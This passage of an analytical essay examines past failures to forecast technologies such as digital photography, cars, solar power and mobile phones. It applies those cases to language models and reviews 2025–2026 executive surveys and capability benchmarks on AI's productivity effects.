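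*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) found that Kodak anticipated digital photography and invested in it, contrary to the common belief that the company ignored it. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with 27 former decision-makers. Kodak engineer Steve Sasson built the first portable digital camera in 1975. By 1978 Kodak was forecasting that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, which is roughly what happened. The company then set up separate digital units, bought imaging firms, launched dozens of digital products and hired two chief executives from outside. It held the top market share in digital cameras in the mid-2000s but still went bankrupt in 2012.

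Part of Vinokurova and Kapoor's explanation is that, until the late 1990s, Kodak's leaders wanted digital products to be as profitable as film, which hardly anything was. Suppose film earns \$60 on every \$100 of sales and digital cameras earn \$5. Managers who insist on \$60 will reject every digital project, even though \$5 is better than nothing once film sales collapse. Kodak also didn't know which digital products people would buy. And film kept growing for more than a decade after the first digital cameras went on sale in the mid-1980s, so digital projects looked like failures in comparison.

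Steve Blank, who teaches at Stanford University, writes in *Why large organizations still struggle with disruption* that innovators in large organisations rarely have direct access to senior leaders. Sasson did have access, and he and his manager presented the camera to Kodak's senior management several times. The managers objected that customers would not want to look at photographs on a television, that the pictures were poor and that the camera cost too much. In 1975 these objections were reasonable. Kodak's photocopiers are a better example of its alleged rigidity. Its 1976 copier alarmed Xerox, but Kodak was used to selling through dealers and never built the national sales and service network that the copier business needed.

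Former Kodak managers have an interest in this version of events, but Vinokurova and Kapoor checked their memories against documents from the time. A company of Kodak's size must also have produced many forecasts, and people are more likely to keep the one that came true. The evidence still shows that watching a new technology, and even correctly predicting when it will arrive, does not save a firm whose profits depend on the old one. Google was in a similar position with its search advertising. The insurance company, however, would have been glad to spend less on letters and had nothing like Kodak's 1978 forecast, so the Kodak case does not rule out the organisational explanation for firms of that kind.

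### Products that start out worse

In *Blind to Disruption*, Blank uses American carriage makers to warn today's chief executives. The first cars were loud, unreliable, expensive and unsuited to dirt roads, and most carriage makers dismissed them. Ford's Model T came out in 1908 at \$825 and cost as little as \$260 by the 1920s. By 1925 nearly all the carriage makers were gone.

Clayton Christensen, a business professor, developed the theory of disruption in the 1990s to explain why competent managers make this mistake. A disruptive product is worse than the existing one by the standards of a firm's main customers, but a few people want it because it is cheaper, smaller or simpler. Christensen's main example was disk drives. Around 1981, minicomputer makers could buy eight-inch drives that held 60 megabytes. The new 5.25-inch drives held 10 megabytes and cost about four times as much per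 megabyte. The established drive makers asked their customers, learned that they didn't want the small drives, and left the product to new companies, which sold it for use in desktop computers.

The small drives then improved faster than the customers' needs grew. Suppose minicomputer makers need 60 megabytes and their needs rise by 20% a year, while the small drive's capacity rises by 50% a year. The drive starts with a sixth of the capacity they need and catches up in about eight years. By then, the new companies have all the experience of making it. A firm should look at how fast a poor product is improving as well as how poor it is. An insurer that tried GPT-3 in 2021, found most of its letters unusable and never tested a later model would have made the same mistake as the established drive makers.

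Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation fits fewer cases than its fame suggests. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of his examples and reported in 2015 that only seven met all four of the theory's main conditions. Cars are also an awkward example, because a disruptive product normally starts at the cheap end of the market and the first cars were luxuries. Only the Model T fits well.

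Blank's figure of one survivor among more than 4,000 carriage makers is also unreliable, although the industry did collapse. He writes that only Studebaker moved into cars, but later in the same article he refers to three firms that survived. The other two are Fisher Body, which two brothers founded after working at a carriage firm, and Durant-Dort, which never made cars itself but whose co-founder went on to create General Motors. Several carriage firms that Blank leaves out did switch, including those behind the Auburn, Moon, Velie and Detroit Electric cars, although none of them was still making cars by 1945. The starting figure is uncertain too, since a 2010 New York Times article put the number of carriage companies at 13,800 in 1890 and 90 in 1920.

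The others may also not have been wrong to stay out. The economist Steven Klepper counted about 270 American car makers in 1909 and nine in 1941, so a carriage maker who switched would probably have failed anyway. Blank himself points out that skills in wood and leather did not transfer easily to engines, and that most small and midsize firms couldn't raise the money to retool. An owner who kept making carriages while people bought them, and then sold the workshop, may have done better than one who put everything into making cars. Some of these owners may have understood what was happening but had no useful way to respond.

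### Growth that compounds

Forecasters can go badly wrong even when the growth rate is constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year, 8 after three years and 1,024 after ten. Extending the first year's growth in a straight line gives 2, 4 and 11 for the same years. After three years the forecast is half the true value, which might pass for an ordinary error, but after ten years it is too low by a factor of 93.

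Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth "exponential growth bias." In Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's classic experiment, published in 1975, participants saw the start of a rapidly growing series and had to continue it. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of them gave answers below half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it.

People continued an exponential series $y = e^{bx}$ as if its growth rate were $\beta b$ instead of $b$, with $\beta$ typically below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles every year, $b$ is 0.69, so even a $\beta$ of 0.2 means treating growth of 100% a year as growth of about 15%. A follow-up study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, found that showing people more of the series did not help. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, criticises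 the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists kept citing during the COVID-19 pandemic. But later experiments with other designs have found the same bias, so the general conclusion does not depend on the 1975 experiment.

The pandemic provided a test outside the laboratory. In March 2020, recorded cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that Americans thought cases rose by about the same number each day, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. A short reminder that cases kept doubling made their estimates more realistic. Errors are much larger over a month. If 974 people are infected and cases grow by 26% a day, cases will reach about a million in 30 days, but the median guess in *Intuition and exponential growth* was 15,000. People guessed more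 accurately when they were given the doubling time instead of the daily percentage.

Governments had epidemiologists who could do this arithmetic. Yet *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that heads of state failed to respond or played down the virus in the early phases, and that the bias appears even in people with advanced training in mathematics. Politicians had other reasons to hesitate. Closing schools and businesses was extremely expensive, and too few people were being tested to know the true number of cases. The swine flu of 2009 had also turned out milder than many had feared, which gave them reason to apply a hype discount to the new warnings.

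Energy experts underestimated solar power despite having years to study it. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The Economist noted in 2024 that the world passed that figure in 2016. The agency's projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate was about 40%. Even Greenpeace, an environmental group that wanted solar power to succeed, projected only 921 gigawatts by 2030, and capacity reached 1,419 gigawatts in 2023. In fairness, the agency publishes scenarios that assume governments will keep to particular policies, and governments went on to do more. But it kept projecting a slowdown for years after installations had beaten its earlier figures.

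Solar power is a useful comparison because its progress was easy to understand: everyone in the industry knew what a price per watt meant. Since the 1970s, the price of solar panels had fallen by about a fifth with each doubling of cumulative production. This trend was comparable to the scaling laws and far easier to express in financial terms. If specialists misjudged a trend they could measure in dollars, better benchmarks for language models might not have been enough to prepare executives.

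Exponential growth bias probably explains less of the failure to forecast language models than of the failure to forecast solar power. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and people tend to underestimate that kind of growth. But an executive who had extrapolated the computing power perfectly would still have had to guess what capabilities it would produce. The scaling curves also appeared on logarithmic charts, where steady proportional change looks like a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues found that people's estimates were much more accurate with such charts. Readers of the scaling laws paper therefore already had one of the best known remedies for the bias.

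### The forecast AT&T is supposed to have bought

According to a popular story, the consultancy McKinsey told the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. The actual number was 109 million. In the story, AT&T gave up on mobile phones because of the forecast and later had to pay to get back into the market.

The sources disagree about where the 900,000 figure came from. IEEE-USA InSight, in an article by a historian of engineering, attributes it to a 1983 McKinsey study, whereas American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025) says AT&T commissioned the forecast in 1980. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in the mid-1990s, credited it to AT&T's Bell Labs. In WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, the entrepreneur Craig McCaw finds the figure in 1981 in papers AT&T had filed with the US communications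 regulator. If McCaw did read it then, it cannot have originated in a 1983 study. The sources also differ on what the figure covered, since a newsletter, So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), describes it as a forecast for the whole world. AT&T very probably relied on a forecast of 900,000, but it is unproven that McKinsey made it.

The moral of the story is even less certain. McCaw used AT&T's pessimistic figures to project his cash flow, but he persuaded banks to accept licences as security for loans and bought licences when they cost about \$4.50 for each inhabitant of the area. In 1989 his company paid \$350 per inhabitant for a rival's licences. AT&T had spent \$110 million developing its cellular system, but its licences went to the regional telephone companies when the US government broke up AT&T in 1984. According to American Heritage,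 AT&T gave them up willingly because it underestimated demand, but the breakup would have made them hard to keep. Ten years after the breakup, AT&T bought McCaw's company for more than \$11 billion.

Other forecasters also underestimated cell phone adoption. Motorola had built the first handheld cell phone, yet in 1980 it projected only 207,399 phones in ten large American markets for 2000, according to Time's *Shocker*. In Fortune, Leinster (1984) expected nearly a million subscribers by 1990, but there were already 3.5 million by the end of 1989. In 1994, when growth was plain to see, a research firm forecast a total of 60 to 90 million for 2004, less than half the actual 182 million.

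These forecasters knew that people wanted mobile phones, because at least 25,000 Americans were on waiting lists in 1980. But they considered only the customers for a phone that cost thousands of dollars and usually stayed in a car. As phones became cheap and small, subscriptions rose from 900,000 in 1987 to 109 million in 2000, or about 45% a year. An insurer that commissioned a forecast of language models in 2020 could have received a similarly mistaken one, based on what GPT-3 cost and how often it made mistakes at the time.

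### When the sceptics were right

All these technologies succeeded. A list like this makes every sceptic look foolish, because hardly anyone writes about executives who ignored a technology that later failed.

Telephone companies lost large sums in the late 1990s because they too readily believed claims about the growth of internet traffic. In 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut* reports that more than a dozen companies built expensive networks because of such claims. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, traffic had perhaps grown that fast for a few months in 1995 and 1996, but it doubled only every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade. Over six years, doubling every 90 days multiplies traffic by about 16 million, while doubling once a year multiplies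 it by 64.

TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) points out that the Commerce Department's only source was a telephone interview with someone at the market-research company JD Power. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that companies spent \$150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and \$50 billion elsewhere. These companies expected exponential growth but had the wrong rate, and the internet's operators were not publishing the data that would have corrected it.

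The metaverse, a shared virtual world that people would enter through headsets or screens, is closer in time to ChatGPT. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to pursue it. Four months later, Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day there. Far fewer than that now visit a metaverse every day, unless one counts ordinary video games. Disney set up a metaverse unit of about 50 people and closed it in March 2023. Meta's metaverse division, which also makes headsets and smart glasses, lost about \$58 billion from 2021 to 2024.

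In early 2022, a board that backed the most talked-about technology might well have chosen the metaverse, even though OpenAI was already selling its tuned language models to anyone who signed up. The view that leaders treat talk about technology as entertainment doesn't fit this case well, because some leaders did change budgets after hearing such talk. They would have done better to leave those budgets unchanged.

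Suppose 100 much-discussed technologies appear, ten of them transform an industry, and an executive dismisses all 100. The executive is right 90 times, but a writer who collects only the famous successes will find the executive wrong every time. This is selection bias, because the result follows from how the writer chose the cases. Dismissing everything may still be a bad policy, since one missed success can cost a firm more than it saves by avoiding 90 failures, but we can't determine that from the ten misses alone.

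Such lists also leave out firms that behaved the same way and prospered. Kodak spent about the same share of its sales on research as Fujifilm, a rival film maker that survived the move to digital. Someone who studied only Kodak might have blamed its research budget for its failure.

The cases differ a good deal in what people knew and where they went wrong:

| Case | What people knew | What they missed | Likely cause |
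|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid | Digital cameras worked | Film would stop paying for cameras | Belief in the old business model |
| Kodak | Digital would replace film in the 2000s | How to earn enough from it | Film's high profits, unclear demand |
| Carriage makers | Cars existed but were poor | How good and cheap cars would become | Judging an early product; little money to switch |
| Solar power | Prices and installations each year | Fast growth would continue | Assuming a slowdown and fixed policies |
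| COVID-19 | Cases doubled every few days | How many there would be in a month | Exponential growth bias, cost of acting early |
| Mobile phones | People were queuing for them | Cheap handsets would create a mass market | Reasoning from early prices |
| Internet traffic | It was growing | The true rate was far lower than claimed | An unchecked number |
| Metaverse | Virtual worlds existed | Few people wanted to spend hours there | Hype |

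### What was unusual about language models

Firms usually learn about new technology from competitors, customers, suppliers and trade magazines, which are sensible sources for most inventions but were poor ones for language models. Kodak could follow Fujifilm, and a carriage maker could see cars in the street, but OpenAI was not an insurer, publisher, law firm or tutoring company and did not set out to compete with any of them. An insurer that compared itself carefully with other insurers in 2021 would have found that they had no language models either.

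ChatGPT then reached all these industries within weeks. Electricity and computers also changed many industries, but each firm had to buy equipment first, and the process took decades. ChatGPT ran in a web browser, which nearly every office already had, so employees could try it on their own work before their employer had decided whether to adopt it.

Language models also differed in that nobody had specified in advance what they would do. Sasson built a camera to take pictures, and Kodak's managers could argue about whether anyone would want them. Kodak's forecasters in 1978 had a definite product and market, and a rival technology to compare the product with. OpenAI found out what GPT-3 could do only by trying it on various tasks. No product plan listed letters to claimants as a use, so a forecaster at the insurer in 2020 would have had to think of that product before assessing it.

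But every insurer faced the same outside technology, so they could have shared the work of tracking it. Fifty insurers could have split the \$5,000 cost of the letter-writing trial and paid \$100 each. They would have given away few secrets, because none of them owned the model being tested.

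## What the miss cost, and whether it continues

If being unprepared in November 2022 did a firm no harm, even \$100 per insurer would have been wasted. The case for waiting therefore depends partly on what happened to unprepared firms afterwards. By early 2026, economists had surveyed enough executives to make a rough estimate.

### Three years of small effects

For *Firm Data on AI*, economists at central banks and universities asked the same questions of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. These executives are better evidence than a magazine's readers because they belong to standing panels, three of them run by central banks, and the organisers of the American and British panels recruit members by telephone to confirm their identities.

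Across the four countries, 69% of firms were using AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The most common use was generating text with language models, at 41%. The list of technologies also included robots and driverless vehicles, so some of these firms may not have been using language models such as ChatGPT. In the British panel, the share using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year.

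Most of the executives used AI themselves, but not much. In a working week, 28% never used it, 41% used it for up to an hour, and 7% used it for more than five hours. The average was 1.5 hours.

More than 90% of firms said that AI had not changed how many people they employed over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee, the survey's measure of productivity. Including the firms that reported a change, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% and had not changed average employment. For an insurer with \$500 million in sales, 0.29% is about \$1.5 million of extra sales over three years. A firm that adopted AI a year late would have missed only part of that, which strongly supports the executives who waited.

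But the executives were reporting only the effects of their own firm's use of AI. A company that had lost customers to ChatGPT could truthfully answer "no impact", and the survey missed companies that had already closed. It is therefore good evidence about the typical firm, but not about the firms hit hardest.

Other counts of adoption vary widely. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts official American figures up to October 2026, in which 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 had used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use with payment records in which 55.9% of American businesses paid for an AI product in September. A firm where one team pays for a chatbot would count as an adopter in all three measures,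 so none of them shows how much work AI does.

### Why finance chiefs reported more

A second survey from the same winter found larger gains. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives, most of them chief financial officers. On average, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 and expected it to add another 3.0% in 2026.

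Much of the difference comes from the question asked. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 staff, 400 of them clerks, and a program lets the clerks write 10% more letters. Output per worker across the firm rises by about 4%. But nobody pays for letters to claimants, so sales per employee stay the same until the insurer employs fewer clerks or gives them work that brings in money.

Baslandze and colleagues also asked how AI had changed each firm's revenue and number of employees, and subtracted the change in employees from the change in revenue. The result is much closer to the change in sales per employee. By this measure, the average gain was only 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected for 2026. The median firm's gain was zero in both years, so the averages come from a minority of firms, as in the four-country survey.

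The remaining gap, 0.6% in one year against 0.29% in three, could easily come from differences between the samples, since finance and information technology firms were prominent among the 750. Answers also came in broad bands such as "1 to 5%", which makes small averages imprecise. Baslandze and colleagues regard the two surveys as broadly consistent, but the surveys are not fully independent because the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helps run both American panels.

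It is less clear why finance chiefs perceived three times the gain that their own revenue and job figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue arrives later, and the 1.8% gain that executives perceived in 2025 matches what their figures imply for 2026. The executives may instead have overrated the tools, like the experienced programmers who took longer with AI but believed they had saved time. If the revenue was only delayed, it should have appeared by the end of 2026.

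AI adoption was also associated with higher labour productivity in Europe between 2021 and 2025, according to *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026). Two of the strongest links were with image recognition and process automation. If image recognition did raise productivity, the gains took about a decade to show up in European statistics after a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012. However, the study measures only an association, and productive firms may simply adopt more technology of every kind.

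### Who spent the money

A firm that invests late can also lose out if early investors have built something it cannot buy. American investment figures suggest that this has not happened to most firms. Kalyani and Li, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in May 2026, classed nearly a quarter of listed companies as positive about AI by late 2025. These companies' capital spending grew by about 11% in 2025, and those in the top 1% of all firms by assets accounted for 10 of the 11 percentage points. Their research and development spending grew by about 8%, with the same top firms accounting for 7 of the 8 points. Most of the money came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

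These four were mostly building data centres, and three of them (Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft) rent computing power to other firms. An insurer that had planned for language models since 2020 would not have built a data centre, and one with no plan could rent from the same suppliers. If demand for AI disappoints, Kalyani and Li expect a few large firms to bear most of the cost. They also warn that so few suppliers might be able to charge high prices, which firms that rent would pay whether they had started early or late.

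### Companies that lost customers

Averages can hide large declines at individual firms, such as the study-help company Chegg. Its revenue fell from \$767 million in 2022 to \$618 million in 2024, and in October 2025 it announced that it would cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a drop in visitors from Google. A free chatbot could give students much of what they had paid Chegg for each month.

Chegg had problems besides AI. Its shares lost about three-quarters of their value between early 2021 and ChatGPT's release, as students went back to classrooms after the pandemic, and its revenue fell slightly in 2022.

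AI would probably have hurt Chegg even if the company had seen it coming. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, Chegg announced a study assistant built on GPT-4, and its revenue kept falling. If the same product had been ready a year earlier, students would probably still have moved to ChatGPT, which was free. Foresight might have helped more with decisions that had little to do with building AI. In November 2021, Chegg agreed to pay about \$436 million in cash for Busuu, a language-learning app. Managers who thought that programs would soon hold conversations in any language might have offered less, or kept the cash for when revenue fell, though Busuu may have been worth the price anyway.

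Freelancers lost business as well. *Firm Data on AI* cites a study by Ole Teutloff and colleagues estimating that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. So a translation agency in 2021 had far more at stake than an insurer.

### The fall in software shares

In early February 2026, after Anthropic released add-ons that let its AI do legal and other office work, investors sold shares in companies that supply software and data to offices. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16% in a day, and the whole sell-off wiped out roughly \$285 billion in market value.

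Hardly any customers could have left by then, and Thomson Reuters' sales were still growing. A share price can fall this far on expectations alone. A simple formula values a company that earns $E$ a year at

$P = \dfrac{E}{r - g}$

where $r$ is the return that investors demand and $g$ is how fast they expect earnings to grow. With $r$ at 9% and $g$ at 5%, the company is worth 25 times its earnings. If investors lower $g$ to 4%, it is worth 20 times its earnings. The price drops by a fifth because of one percentage point of expected growth, before the company has lost a single sale.

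There is some evidence of lost business since then. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from that summer in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own. What they decided not to buy may have ranged from a whole accounting system to a button on a web page. The figure shows that the investors' fear had a basis, but not that they priced it correctly.

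The sell-off also suggests that AI was still surprising investors more than three years after ChatGPT.

### Modest forecasts and fast progress

The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to have a larger effect in the next three years than in the last three. On average, they forecast that it would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, about 2.3%. British firms that expected job losses thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

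Measures of capability are moving much faster. METR, which tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. If that continued for three years, task length would double nine times, a 512-fold increase. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

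Progress may be accelerating. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's published figures on how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code. The models' perplexity fell by about 2% a year until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 14% a year.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

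Much of this evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) argue that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. They added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

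### Why both could be right

Fast progress and a 1.4% forecast are compatible, because a firm's productivity depends on how much of its work AI can do as well as on how well AI does it. If AI takes over a share $s$ of the firm's working time and makes that part $k$ times as fast, the firm as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

$\dfrac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$

Suppose writing letters takes up 5% of the insurer's working time. A program that makes it 10 times as fast raises the firm's overall speed by 4.7%, and one that makes it 100 times as fast raises it by only 5.2%. But if the program can do 30% of the firm's work 10 times as fast, the gain is 37%. If AI does the work 10 times as fast, the executives' forecast of a 1.4% gain corresponds to AI taking over about 1.5% of all work by the end of 2028.

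The important question is how quickly AI will spread to new kinds of work. Results on judgment matter more for this than another doubling on programming problems.

People who think leaders are underestimating AI again would call 1.5% absurdly low for systems that already complete two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects. They could also point to the British panel, whose members expected in early 2025 that AI would raise productivity by 1.5% and cut employment by 0.8% over three years. Less than a year later, they expected a 1.9% gain and a 1.4% cut. AI forecasters likewise revised their predictions towards faster progress for five years, though two surveys of the panel are too few to establish a pattern.

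People who think the executives are right to expect slow change can cite good evidence. Employers in the World Economic Forum's surveys overestimated automation, and the productivity J-curve is a reason to expect small gains at first. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a wide gap between benchmarks and real work even inside the AI laboratories. At an 80% success rate, the tasks that benchmarks suggested AI could complete were 33 times as long as those it completed in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those it completed at Google.

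A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work doubled every four months, as the benchmarks do, it would be 20 months behind them, and a firm planning for 2029 could almost ignore the difference. But Naam reports that between June and October 2026, task lengths in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that persists, the benchmarks will become a steadily worse guide for firms.

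The executives' forecast of just under 0.5% a year is not low by economists' standards either. *Firm Data on AI* cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% over ten years to what the United States produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and a forecast by two Goldman Sachs economists that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity. These are different measures, but the executives' forecast clearly falls between the two.

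The economists behind the survey trust executives' forecasts partly because executives know their own firms. The panels have a moderate track record of forecasting ordinary sales and employment one year ahead. Firms that forecast sales growth 10 percentage points higher than others went on to grow only about 5 points faster. This record is also little evidence of how well executives can forecast the effects of a technology that most of these firms adopted recently.

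### Figures due by 2029

The economists plan to repeat the four-country survey twice a year, so around the start of 2029 executives can report what AI did over the three years they forecast. The table lists this forecast and others that can be checked later, with a result three times as large in the last column for comparison. A result near the forecast would favour slow change, and one near the last column would be hard to explain except as another underestimate.

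| Figure | Forecast | Due | Three times the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on sales per employee, four countries | +1.4% over three years | Early 2029 | +4.2% |
| AI's effect on employment, four countries | −0.7% over three years | Early 2029 | −2.1% |
| Productivity gain implied by US firms' revenue and jobs | +1.8% in 2026 | Early 2027 | +5.4% |
| Routine clerical work's share of US firms' jobs | Down by just over 2 points in three years | End of 2028 | Down by more than 6 points |

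The survey behind the first two figures can't measure large gains. Executives chose from five answers, and the economists counted the highest, a gain of more than 5%, as 7.5%. If every firm doubled its productivity, the survey average would still be 7.5%. This limit may already matter, because 12% of firms chose the highest answer in their forecasts. If those firms expected an average gain of 20%, the overall forecast would be about 2.9% instead of 1.4%. Adding a few higher answers before 2029 would solve this.

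The economists already match the British panel's answers to company accounts, so they could check whether firms that used AI heavily in 2026 outperformed similar firms that did not. This is more promising than using national productivity statistics, which will not settle the question because they vary by more than half a percentage point from year to year for many other reasons.

Even if leaders' forecast of 1.4% proves correct, that would not prove they had understood AI. They will be right by luck if AI progress stalls in 2027. Their reasoning will have been sound only if AI's capabilities keep growing quickly and firms still change slowly. Checking this requires measures of real work, like OpenAI's and Google's, alongside the productivity figures.

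### Moving too fast

Some firms may now be making the opposite mistake by buying AI without a use for it. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 59% of firms had invested in AI in 2025 and 85% expected to in 2026. Among those that had not invested, 42% considered the technology too immature and 33% were unsure what it could do. Many of the firms that had not invested must still have planned to start within a year. They may have expected better products or been copying other firms, as companies once did with quality circles.

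For most firms, the risk is small. The median firm planned to spend \$35,000 on AI in 2026. If the insurer pays \$30 a month for each of its 1,000 employees to use a chatbot, it spends \$360,000 a year. For an employee who costs \$30 an hour, the subscription pays for itself if it saves one hour a month. The insurer would waste money on people who never open the program, but it could cancel their subscriptions at the next renewal.

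Lay-offs are much harder to reverse. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, describes research on hundreds of AI investments and lay-offs announced by listed American companies over five years. Announcements of AI investment and of lay-offs attributed to AI became more frequent together, and some companies cut jobs first to pay for AI later. Share prices rose at a few companies, such as the payments company Block, but the average reaction was close to zero.

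Ma argues that the cuts are self-defeating because frightened employees use AI poorly. His team found that employees' online reviews were much more negative about AI than about their jobs in general, and that firms whose employees felt better about AI were more productive. But a struggling firm is likely to have both low productivity and unhappy staff, so employees' feelings about AI may not explain the difference. Still, the employees who know which letters a program gets wrong have little reason to tell a manager who is about to dismiss them.

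The argument for waiting applies to dismissals as well as investments. Suppose the insurer's board thinks there is a 60% chance that a program can do the work of 100 clerks. If it can, cutting their jobs would save \$6 million a year. If it can't, the backlog and rehiring would cost \$10 million. Cutting the jobs at once would lose \$0.4 million on average in the first year. Suppose the insurer instead spends three months testing the program on real claims and cuts the jobs only if it works. It would give up \$1.5 million of savings if the program works and avoid the \$10 million loss if it doesn't. The average gain in the first year would be \$2.7 million, before subtracting the small cost of the test.
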